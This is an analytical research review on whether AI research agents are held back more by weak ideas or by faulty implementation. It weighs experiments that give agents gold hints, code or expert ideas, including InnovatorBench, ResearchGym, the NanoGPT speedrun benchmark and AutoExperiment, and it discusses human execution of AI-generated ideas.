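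Some evidence also suggests that models tend to propose ideas they can implement themselves. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 84% of its own ideas for a reinforcement learning task to run, while GPT-5 got only 42% of the same ideas to run. On a second task, training a small language model, the figures were 90% and 78%. GPT-5 may just have been the weaker programmer, and a fair test would also have Claude implement GPT-5's ideas. *AI-Researcher* (2025) reports that its system did better when it chose its own direction than when it followed research instructions, and suggests this is because it chose ideas it could implement. However, language models graded those results, and the two sets of tasks were different.

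The coding explanation does not fit all of Wu and colleagues' results. They describe loss and reward functions as fragile, since a slight mistake can ruin a training run, and data tasks as tolerant of noise. If faulty replication caused the losses, the hint should have done the most harm in loss and reward design, but it helped there. The difference may be how much code the agent had to write. In the reinforcement learning task with the large gain, the training and inference scripts were provided, and the agent had to change only part of one file. A data pipeline has more places where an agent can make a mistake. But this explanation does not cover the three scaffold tasks, which involve no model training and where scores also fell.

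### Other explanations for the fall

The hint may have stopped the agent from exploring, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, judging by results from experiments that didn't involve hints. Agents without hints don't explore much either. In more than 20 runs on one *ResearchGym* task, agents proposed variations on a single recipe under different names. *FML-bench* (2026), which compared six research agents on 18 tasks, found that early convergence and focused exploration were associated with better results, while diversity of solutions was not. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant difference between trying four ideas twice each and trying one idea eight times.

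Shorter runs are a more plausible alternative explanation for the lower scores. The average run shortened only slightly with the hint, from 5.13 hours to 4.87, but run length tended to change in the same direction as the score. Runs were shorter on six of the nine tasks where the score fell and longer on five of the six where it rose. On the mental-states task, the hinted agent finished after 40 minutes, compared with five and a half hours without the hint, although it had 48 hours available. It may have stopped early because it believed it had followed the recipe, or because its pipeline had failed and it gave up. We can't tell which from the run times alone. Shorter runs can't explain every drop, since the hinted agent spent longer on the maths-selection task and its score still fell by 52 points.

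Poor selection of the final submission accounts for roughly 2 of the 10 points lost. The score for the agent's best submissions fell from 24.54 to 16.67, a smaller drop than for its final submissions. On two of the nine tasks, the hinted agent submitted work about as good as the unhinted agent's best, then finished with something worse.

The benchmark's usual deduction for opening a hint doesn't seem to have applied in this experiment, so it probably doesn't explain the results. On the mental-states task, the hinted agent scored 5.00, the same as two other models got without a hint. On one scaffold task, the best score was 20.00 with and without the hint.

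Chance is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Wu and colleagues report one score per task in each condition, with no repeat runs. Across the 20 tasks, the fall of 10.1 points is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. High scores were also rare and erratic. On one data augmentation task, a model called GLM-4.5 scored 85.15 and the other three models scored zero. Claude's two excellent results without a hint may also have been lucky, in which case a second run without the hint might have shown the same drop. The domain averages are even weaker evidence because each rests on only two to five tasks.

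The results also may not carry over to other models. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average of the four models in the benchmark, so its average had the most room to fall. GPT-5 scored zero on 14 of the 20 tasks without a hint, and no hint could have lowered those scores. The results are therefore good evidence that the hint failed to lift the Claude Sonnet 4 agent anywhere near the reference solution, but much weaker evidence that hints do harm on average.

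### Hints for newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with the models of late 2026. The closest experiment is the hint condition in *ResearchGym*, which appeared in February 2026 but used GPT-5, a model from 2025. The hint described the core idea of the withheld method in a few sentences, without code or settings. The table shows scores as a fraction of the reference solution's score.

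| Task | No hint, mean of three runs | No hint, best of three | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Splitting materials science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Matching images and text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | no valid result |
| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
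| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Whether the hint helped depends on whether the hinted run is compared with the best or the mean of the three unhinted runs. On average, the hinted score is 0.23 lower than the best and 0.14 higher than the mean, which is the fairer comparison for a single run. Much of the gain over the mean comes from the materials task, where two of the three unhinted runs produced no valid result. *ResearchGym* concludes that execution is a stronger bottleneck than ideas, because the hinted runs remained below the baselines even with a proven idea. That reasonably describes what was still missing, but it doesn't mean the hint was useless. With only five tasks, the average difference could easily have had the opposite sign.

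*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on inventing a better version of one component of a machine learning system. In one condition, the agents received derivations, key steps and reasoning from the papers behind the existing methods. The gains were generally modest, went mostly to the stronger of these models, and were no larger than those agents could get from ordinary trial and revision. Lyu and colleagues infer that agents have enough knowledge but struggle to turn it into testable hypotheses. However, the experiment is a weak test of gold ideas, because the agents already had the full code of the existing methods and the extra material explained those methods without revealing a better one.

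### Why a small gain does not vindicate the agent's ideas

As in the two-stage project, a small gain from a gold idea doesn't mean that the agent's own ideas were good. In *InnovatorBench*, the hinted agent scored 13.88 when given a solution that scores about 80. The 66-point gap can't be due to a bad idea, so it measures what the agent lost after it had the idea, not how good its own ideas were.

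Unlike in that project, dividing the baseline score by the hinted score doesn't recover the quality of the ideas here. The result is 24.01 / 13.88 = 1.73, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1. These scores aren't success rates, and the hint also changed how reliably the agent could carry out the rest of the work.

The *ResearchGym* task on learning without forgetting shows that the gain from a hint can be misleading. With the hint, the agent built a faithful version of the published method and reached 78.5% accuracy. Its best run without the hint reached 80.4%. The gain alone would suggest that the recipe the agent kept reinventing was at least as good as the idea from a prize-worthy conference paper. But the paper's researchers reached 88.0% with their idea, and the supplied baseline reached 86.8%. The agent's implementation of the published idea scored almost ten points below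 the researchers' own, and nobody knows how many points the agent's idea lost in the same way. A fair comparison of the two ideas would need someone who could implement both well.

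## Human researchers carrying out human and AI ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from human experts and from an AI, varying only the source of the idea. In MLRC-Bench and InnovatorBench, an agent does this work.

### The ideas and the rules for carrying them out

The ideas came from an earlier study by the same team. The study collected proposals from 49 experts in natural language processing and from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The proposals described new ways of prompting a language model, on seven topics such as coding, factual accuracy and social bias. The team standardized the writing style, and experts then rated the proposals without knowing their source (*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, 2026). The agent had the advantage of being able to generate thousands of short ideas. It then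 removed duplicates, expanded the rest into proposals and ranked them (Li and Chen, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026).

For the execution study, participants named their preferred topics, and Si and colleagues assigned each of them a random idea from those topics without revealing whether a human or an AI had written it. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea. Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. The pay was $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and participants could develop the project into their own publication.

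Participants could change experimental details such as the dataset, the model or the methods used for comparison, but not the proposed method. They listed every change, and Si and colleagues checked the lists. Human ideas needed 2.9 changes on average and AI ideas 3.1. Some changes were unavoidable, as when one AI proposal called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Si and colleagues stopped one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the method.

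Finally, 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas. They gave each project four or five reviews, using a form that closely matched the one from the earlier study.

### Scores before and after execution

The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Before execution, "effectiveness" is a prediction of how well the method will work. Afterwards it is a judgment of the results.

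| | Human: before | Human: after | Change | AI: before | AI: after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas score higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution and lower on every measure after it. When scores are averaged for each idea, giving 43 data points, the AI ideas' lead before execution and their larger drop are significant on all four measures. The human ideas' lead after execution is not significant on any of them.

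Si and colleagues also ran the final comparison with each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point. The human lead becomes significant on excitement, effectiveness and overall score, though still not on novelty. But counting the reviews separately exaggerates the evidence, because reviews of the same project cover the same idea and the same person's work and so aren't independent. Si and colleagues accept that they can't confirm their preregistered hypothesis that human and AI ideas would differ after execution.

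The drop is significant even though the final difference is not. On effectiveness, the AI ideas fell by 1.83 points more than the human ideas, which is the sum of their lead before execution (1.17) and their deficit afterwards (0.66). Nearly two thirds of the drop therefore comes from the earlier lead. The results show that experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but leave open whether the AI ideas were actually worse.

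The reviewers' comments suggest why the ratings fell. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that the idea would be exciting if it did. Afterwards, almost all discussed the results, and many noticed that comparisons were missing or that the method needed a lot of computing. A smaller part of the fall comes from overly ambitious plans. In six AI proposals, but no human ones, participants replaced the planned evaluations by people with automatic scoring. For one of the six, a planned study with native speakers had been a major reason for the high excitement scores. Leaving out all six hardly changes the results.

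### What competent execution isolates

In the invented two-stage project, this experiment is like keeping the code correct and varying the ideas. Suppose one source's ideas work 30% of the time and another's 50%. An agent that implements only a tenth of them correctly would succeed in 3% of projects with the first source and 5% with the second, a difference few experiments could detect. With a reliable implementer, the success rates would be 30% and 50%.

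Because humans carry out the ideas, the experiment can't show how an AI would do with them. The ranking might change, since models may differ in which ideas they can get to run, as GPT-5's trouble with Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas suggested. An experimenter would also have to give both sets of ideas to an AI to measure such an interaction.

It is harder to judge whether the participants treated both kinds of idea alike. Reviewers found the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and gave the code the same average score. However, participants spent an average of 112.6 hours on a human idea and 93.7 on an AI idea. They were somewhat more familiar with the topics of the AI ideas, which may have saved time, or those ideas may have been simpler. Participants may also have stopped sooner when an idea looked unpromising, especially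 since they could publish a successful project. Hiding the source wouldn't prevent this, because they would be reacting to the idea itself. If this happened, lower effort explains part of the AI ideas' deficit.

The projects also differ from ordinary research because the researchers were not allowed to change the method. A researcher whose first experiment fails usually revises the idea, and some of these ideas might have become good after a revision or two, but the scores only measure the ideas as first written.

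### Three things called a gold idea

The "gold" idea an experimenter gives an agent may be one that experts rate highly, one that an expert proposed, or one already known to work. The execution study shows how much these can differ.

Ratings given to ideas before execution are a poor predictor of results. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after execution was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For the excitement scores of AI ideas, it was −0.32. These figures are imprecise because they rest on 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas. But experts in the earlier study also agreed with one another on only 56.1% of rankings, as Li and Chen point out, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An experimenter who used the top-rated proposal as the oracle would have little reason to expect a better result than from a random one.

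Language models have similar trouble when they judge ideas. Li and Chen assembled 26 pairs of proposals, each containing the version of an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite that a model had produced in one go. A model that saw only the text preferred the rewrite in 10 pairs and the researchers' version in 13, and gave contradictory answers on the other 3. Some of the rewrites might have worked better, so choosing them wasn't necessarily an error.

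*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) instead checked whether AI ideas based on literature from before June 2023 resembled influential papers published later. Among 100 ideas from a system that searched the literature, those a model judged more novel tended to match such papers less well (correlation −0.29). This measure has its own bias, since an original idea that nobody pursued scores zero.

Experts' ideas aren't reliably good either. Even when a capable person carried them out, a typical one did not clearly beat existing methods. In Si and colleagues' study, the human ideas averaged 4.78 for effectiveness, on a scale where 3 means mostly on par with existing methods and 5 means mixed results with small gains. Their overall score averaged 3.97, which corresponds to a paper that a major conference would reject.

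### How hindsight inflates headroom

The agents in MLRC-Bench and InnovatorBench received ideas already known to work. The experimenter picks such an idea after its result is known and leaves out the alternatives that failed. No idea generator has those results when it makes a proposal.

A variation on the two-stage project shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent's ideas work 10% of the time, an expert's ideas work 30%, and the agent implements any idea correctly half the time.

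| Source of the idea | Success rate | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.05 | |
| Expert | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Already known to work | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The measured headroom of the idea stage is 0.45, but an agent that generated ideas as well as an expert would gain only 0.10. The headroom is *q*(1 − *p*), as in the original project, while the gain from expert-level ideas is *q*(*e* − *p*), where *e* is the reliability of the expert's ideas. The two are equal only if the expert's ideas are always right.

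The missing 0.35 comes from testing. An expert who carried out ten independent ideas would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that works. This would take about 1,000 hours of skilled work, at the roughly 100 hours per project in Si and colleagues' study. The agent would need about 34 equally reliable tests of its own ideas to have the same chance. Giving the agent an idea already known to work therefore also gives it the result of many experiments, and the benefit of both is counted toward the idea stage.

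Selection has the same effect on AI ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed and implemented 50 changes to a method for training a small model to solve maths problems. The best change raised accuracy from 48.0% to 60.4%. Another agent given that change as a gold idea would benefit from 50 attempts without having to make them.

Li and Chen argue that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with, because researchers change it as results come in. These revisions add more hindsight, since the final version may already avoid problems that only the experiments revealed.

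This bias can't explain why the agents' average scores fell when they received human ideas or solutions, because hindsight should have made those ideas more useful. The bias matters when the gain is large. An experimenter can then estimate how much of the gain is realistic by adding a condition that supplies untested expert ideas, chosen at random.

Predicting which ideas will work would narrow the gap between an expert's proposals and ideas already known to work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that a language-model system did better than human experts at predicting, before anyone ran the experiments, which AI research ideas would work.

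Choosing among one's own ideas may be harder. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to propose small experiments based on recent papers and rank them. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, so the failures stayed in the data. Model judges rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new. Each model's top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had proposed first.

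### Comparisons from 2026

Several newer comparisons set untested AI ideas against human ideas that had already succeeded. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote proposals from the literature available in 2025, and experts compared some of these proposals blind with papers published in 2026. The AI proposals trailed the papers most in expected success. In the earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones, but those human ideas were also untested. Published papers are a much stronger comparison group, so the new result doesn't show that AI ideas have got worse or that experts have got better at spotting weak ones.

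The same problem affects *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026), which compared 912 AI economics papers with 41 human ones from two leading journals and attributed 71% of the difference in quality to ideas and 29% to execution. The human papers had passed peer review at those journals, and the scoring models judged each idea from a summary of the abstract and introduction, which researchers normally finish after they know their results. Li also didn't swap any ideas or rerun any research. The 71% matches the standardised gap in idea scores (2.23) divided by the sum of that gap and the execution gap (0.90). It measures how far apart the two groups scored, so it can't be used to predict how much better the AI papers would be with human ideas.

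Publication may also affect which kinds of human ideas get compared with AI ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers. The models justified 47% to 64% of their ideas by the need to connect separate lines of work, while 12% of the papers used this justification. Researchers may propose fewer such ideas, or propose many and publish few.

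Unlike the execution study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had an AI carry out experiments for both people and models. On eight unpublished AI research problems, 24 human experts and 20 models described the experiments they wanted. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code, and was not told whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The main measure is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed.

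Claude Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the expert's computing time. OpenAI's o1 had a ratio of 0.07. It dates from the same year as the model that generated the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study, so the disappointing results of those ideas may be weak evidence about current models. The comparison also used the best of at least two experts on each problem, which favoured the humans.

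However, the two studies test different skills. *TasteVal* gave both people and models a fixed problem and let them revise their plans after every result, which Si and colleagues had forbidden. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 of the models' final submissions for components with no precedent in the literature, and it found none. The experts' submissions contained none either. The problems also came with a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the ratio for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

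Open problems may be much harder for these models. Claude Opus 4.8 came close to the best experts in *TasteVal* when it chose the experiments itself, with a ratio of 0.84. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a six-day study in which an agent running on the same model received the starting points of two human teams that were preparing conference papers. The agent completed a lot of engineering but made no substantive progress on either problem, and experts rejected both of its papers. Because the agent both chose the direction and did the work, the rejections don't show which went wrong.

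## Hints of increasing detail in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model in the least time. Contestants modify the current record script and submit the new version if it is faster. Each record therefore comes with an idea known to work, the code that implements it, and the older code it improved on. An experimenter can give any of these to an agent and time the script the agent produces.

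The model is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Contestants train it on eight Nvidia H100 processors until its loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next piece of text, falls to 3.28 on a fixed sample of web pages. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Some changes were as small as a new value for one setting. Others spread beyond the competition. For example, developers later used Muon, an optimizer (an algorithm that updates a model's weights), to train much larger models.

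### Nineteen steps with a known answer

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks out of the first 21 records. In each task the agent receives the script of one record and tries to reach the speed of the next. One record has no task because its whole gain came from upgrading PyTorch, the programming library. The agent works without help or with one of three hints:

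- **Pseudocode:** an outline of the code change, written partly as code and partly in English.
- **Text description:** an explanation of what changed and why it helped.
- **Mini-paper:** a summary of the change in the form of a research paper.

Two further conditions combine the pseudocode with the text description, or supply all three hints. The score is the *fraction of speedup recovered*:

FSRᵢ = (tᵢ − t′ᵢ₊₁) / (tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁)

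Here tᵢ is the training time of the starting record, tᵢ₊₁ is the time of the next human record, and t′ᵢ₊₁ is the time of the agent's script. Record 12, for example, cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. An agent that started from record 11 and reached 6.5 minutes would score (7.2 − 6.5) / (7.2 − 5.03) ≈ 32%. A script that is no faster than the starting one scores 0%, and one that matches the human record scores 100%.

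The benchmark's overall score is the unweighted average over the tasks, although the human improvements behind them range from 13.6 minutes saved on the first task to 3.5 seconds on the last. One second of timing noise changes the score by about 0.1 points on the first task and 28 points on the last.

### What the agents recovered

Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025 or shortly before, each with five search procedures. The simplest procedure makes many separate attempts from the starting script and keeps the best. The others build on earlier attempts, and two of them include debugging steps. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 6,840 runs of about ten hours each. The table averages the scores over the five procedures.

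| Model | Pseudocode | Text | Mini-paper | Pseudocode and text | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% | 33% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% | 16% | 23% |

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The best result for any combination of model and procedure was 46%, from o3-mini with all three hints. R1 generally scored lower with a single hint than with none, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to buggy attempts at complicated changes. InnovatorBench's agent also lost points when it received the solution. But R1 recovered as much as 41% with all three hints, which suggests that it could make some use of the human ideas.

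The averages overstate how well some models typically did. Zhao and colleagues also calculated the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to zero on it, so a minority of good runs produced most of their average scores.

### The gap after the pseudocode hint

With pseudocode, o3-mini still missed 59% of the speedup, mostly because it failed to turn the outline into code that was both correct and fast. Bad ideas can't explain the shortfall, because a person had already made each change to the same starting script, and the human scripts ran at almost exactly their published speeds on Zhao and colleagues' machines. Poor selection is unlikely to explain much of it either, because the search procedure timed every attempt by the same measure used for the final score.

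The models failed in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's crashing scripts gradually came to outnumber its working ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scripts tended to crash less often than the other models' but recovered little of the speedup. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it favored safer code over implementing the faster methods correctly. Procedures with explicit debugging steps did no better overall than comparable ones without them.

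Some of the 59% may come from the hint itself. The model that drafted the pseudocode was instructed to give high-level logic and avoid implementation details. A change that works only with particular settings could fail if the hint leaves them out. Zhao and colleagues report no attempts by human engineers working from the same hints, so it is unknown how much a competent programmer would have recovered.

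Another possible cause is that the models didn't know about a programming tool, which Zhao and colleagues tested on record 12. That record depends on FlexAttention, a PyTorch module for writing fast versions of attention, the operation a language model uses to relate words to one another. PyTorch's developers released FlexAttention in August 2024, possibly too late for R1 and o3-mini to have learned about it in training. METR describes the human contribution as essentially switching to the new module, so the idea was simple once the module existed.

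The experimenters added material from a blog post that explained FlexAttention and gave examples of its use. The scores fell from 9% to 7% for R1 and from 10% to 6% for o3-mini. At the published times, those drops amount to only about three and five seconds out of a possible 130. More importantly, both models still missed more than 90% of the speedup even with this material, so not knowing the module can't have been the only obstacle.

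The design can't measure the opposite substitution, in which an agent keeps its own idea and receives gold code. In the invented two-stage project, an experimenter could repair the code for any idea. In the speedrun, the human script for a record already contains the human idea, so supplying the script supplies both. An experimenter can therefore split the shortfall into the hint's gain and the remaining gap only by supplying the idea first.

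### Why the hints are not a scale

o3-mini's scores fell as the hints appeared to offer more help, from 41% with pseudocode to 20% with text and 16% with the mini-paper. The prompt for drafting the mini-paper included an instruction to add the pseudocode. If the drafts did include it, o3-mini did worse with the same pseudocode plus further explanation.

Length is one possible reason. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3-mini makes poorer use of long prompts, while R1's reasoning benefits from them. Padding the pseudocode with irrelevant text until it was as long as the mini-paper could test this. Without such a test, the effects of a hint's length and content can't be separated.

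The hints also vary in quality. R1 drafted all of them from the real code changes, and people then checked and corrected the drafts, but some errors remained. For example, the text hint for the first task describes a learning rate increase from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as threefold. The numbers are correct, so an agent that followed the description instead would train with a rate far too high.

The agent's instructions also changed when a hint was added, which is a less obvious problem. Without a hint, the prompt told the agent to consider several ideas, write pseudocode for each step and think about likely difficulties before coding. With a hint, it asked only for the finished code. Adding the gold idea therefore removed an explicit planning step, whereas a clean substitution would leave the rest of the system unchanged. This may have contributed to R1's losses with single hints, but probably not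 much, since R1 reasons at length before answering anyway.

For R1, the measured headroom of the idea stage is mostly negative with one hint and positive with all three, although the underlying idea is the same. An experiment that tested only one hint format could have reached either conclusion.

### Starting from the agent's own code

The agent starts all 19 tasks from a human script, even when it gets no hint. This is another substitution, because in a real project the agent would have to build on its own earlier work, including any errors.

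Zhao and colleagues removed this help in a cumulative experiment, where the agent had to build each improvement on its own script from the previous task. The agent used o3-mini, all three hints and the search procedure that had given the best score. It recovered about 60% of the human speedup on the first task. On the second task, which introduced Muon, it recovered about 20%, compared with about 60% when it started from the human record. On the third task it recovered nothing.

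On the second task, the gold starting code therefore adds about 40 points. Part of this gain may come from making the hint usable, because each hint describes the difference between two human scripts. The third improvement, for instance, refines Muon, so its hint would be of little use if the agent's version of Muon was faulty or missing. The interaction between gold hints and gold starting code would then be positive, but the experiment has no runs without hints that could confirm this.

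Some of the fall may also be an artefact of the scoring, because the formula measures progress from the time of the human record. Using the published times, an agent that recovers 60% of the first speedup has a script that takes 36.84 minutes, while the human record takes 31.4. Suppose the agent then saves 6.5 minutes, as much as the human contributor saved with Muon. Its script now takes 30.34 minutes, and it scores (31.4 − 30.34) / 6.5 = 0.16. Measured from the agent's own starting time, the same improvement would score 1.

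The scoring would be even harsher on the third task. An agent that had recovered 20% on the second would start at 30.1 minutes and would have to save 5.2 minutes, twice what the human improvement saved, just to score zero. Zhao and colleagues don't specify which starting time they used. If they used the human one, the agent may have kept improving its script while its early shortfall lowered its score again at every step. The agent fell behind the human records quickly in either case, but the reason depends on which starting time they used.

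### Records that the models may remember

The speedrun's scripts and discussions are public, so the answers may be in a model's training data. An agent that has memorized the next record effectively has a hint even in the no-hint condition. This raises the baseline and makes the idea stage appear to have less room for improvement. If the model has also memorized the code, it has help with implementation in every condition, so the gap that remains after a hint understates how much the agent would lose at implementation on an unfamiliar problem.

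Zhao and colleagues could not rule out memorisation, but they point out that neither R1 nor o3-mini accurately reproduced the human speedups. Any memorisation was therefore not enough for those models to solve the tasks.

There is direct evidence for newer models. In a July experiment, METR (2026) started agents from record 12, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". It first used a technique from record 14 and later added one from record 19, which it called a "known big speedup". Both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could name specific later records when METR asked directly. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but its changes closely resembled records 18, 22 and 24. METR left these runs out of its main results.

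An agent that recalls a research paper has no unfair advantage over human contestants, who could read the same papers. METR's April analysis found that contributors had imported or adapted the ideas behind nearly all of the first 20 records, and Muon was the only invention among them. The agent's advantage is unfair only if it knows that a particular technique went on to win in this competition.

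An experimenter can avoid answers the models already know by starting from a recent record, as METR did for its main runs. It chose record 78, from March 2026, and none of the models it questioned knew the records that followed. But recent scripts already contain improvements made by AI agents, so fewer of the easy gains that agents tend to find may remain. The experimenter must also wait for people to set later records before turning them into hints.

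### Agents on the speedrun since then

Agents soon began to set records too. *Progress over Points* (2025) reports that a system built on OpenAI's o3 beat the leading script of August 2025 after 90 rounds of revision, mainly by doing some of the optimizer's calculations at lower numerical precision. By April 2026 the official history credited four records jointly to a person and an AI agent. One of the agents was Aster, which repeatedly improves a program when given a way to score it (Bicker, *Aster*, 2026). Another agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

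METR judged the ideas in all four records to be fairly shallow, but no shallower than recent human contributions picked at random. The records don't show how much the people directed the work or how many attempts failed. In June 2026, an AI system from Recursive lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds (Wang, 2026).

METR's July runs give a better picture of unaided performance because they include the failures. Each of six agents started from record 78 and could spend up to $10,000 on computing and model use. METR then retimed the agents' scripts many times to remove lucky results. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly equal to one or two human contributions. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved no speedup that remained after retiming. The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best agents, but described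 the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

Two experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect are more directly relevant to the question of ideas and implementation. Both used another track of the competition, which counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that an agent running on Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps in May, compared with a human record of 2,990. That agent and another running on GPT-5.5 used about 10,000 training runs in total, and staff intervened around 100 times.

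Both agents could read other contestants' public submissions, which worked much like gold hints. The Opus agent's record relied on an optimizer variant it found in one of these submissions after staff restarted the agent. When Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. These agents could evidently combine other people's ideas and turn them into working code, which the models of early 2025 had mostly failed to do. The bottleneck may have moved towards ideas, as it did in the two-stage project when implementation improved. However, the novelty rule also prohibited the agents from building on known methods, so it is a harsher condition than withholding hints.

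In August, Prime Intellect ran 18 models without internet access, some for more than a week (*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*). The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 with no hint except that a better method existed. Calculated like the fraction of speedup recovered, that is (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 82%. Claude Opus 5 reached 54% and GPT-5.5 reached 8%. For most models, these are the best of several runs, and Fable 5 had closed only 41% of the gap after 24 hours.

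No agent invented a fundamentally new method, and a model without internet access can still use what it learned in training. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models arrived at similar winning ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. These shared ideas can't explain why one model beat another, but a lack of better ideas may still have limited all of them.

The stronger agents repeated experiments with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the script had changed. Weaker agents often took a crash as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on row normalization, a way of rescaling the optimizer's updates, because of bugs in its own code.

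## Supplying working code: AutoExperiment, SUPER and RECLAIM

In the speedrun, giving an agent the winning script would also have given it the winning idea. Reproduction experiments avoid this problem. The agent repeats a published experiment and tries to get the same result, so it always starts with the paper's idea, and the experimenter can vary how much correct code to supply with it.

### Removing functions from working code

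Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, built the AutoExperiment benchmark from the code of four machine learning papers. Other researchers had already replicated all four, and Kim and colleagues checked that the code still produced the published results. They picked out 85 functions, averaging about 26 lines, that do the core work of the experiments.

AutoExperiment masks a function by replacing its contents with an instruction that stops the program with an error. The agent receives the rest of the code, the command that runs the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code gives. Masking more functions gradually changes the task from completing a nearly intact copy of the original code towards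 writing everything from scratch.

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | Expected for two if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions missing, most models hardly ever passed. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their pass rates are out of date, but how the rates change as more functions are removed is still informative.

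Most of the fall from one missing function to two follows from the difficulty of a single function. As in the two-stage project, the success rates of independent steps multiply, so the last column gives the square of each model's rate for one function. The observed rates are all lower, but Kim and colleagues tested only 94 pairs, so three of the four shortfalls could easily be chance, and GPT-4o mini's is borderline. For five functions, the same calculation gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a pass rate of 0.6%, which fits the near-total failure. So there is little sign that combining functions creates a difficulty of its own.

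The possible gain from supplying a gold function therefore depends on how many others are missing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supplying one of two missing functions adds 27 points, and supplying the last one could add up to 63.5.

Some of the fall may instead be due to the spending limit, which was $1 of model use per run, however many functions were missing. Runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 90 cents on average, so some probably reached the limit.

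The mix of papers also changes along the curve. One of the four papers has 33 of the 85 functions (39%), but it accounts for 54% of the possible pairs and 86% of the possible sets of five. Kim and colleagues sampled at random, so the tests at the far end of the curve mostly came from this paper. If it is harder than the others, the curve is too steep.

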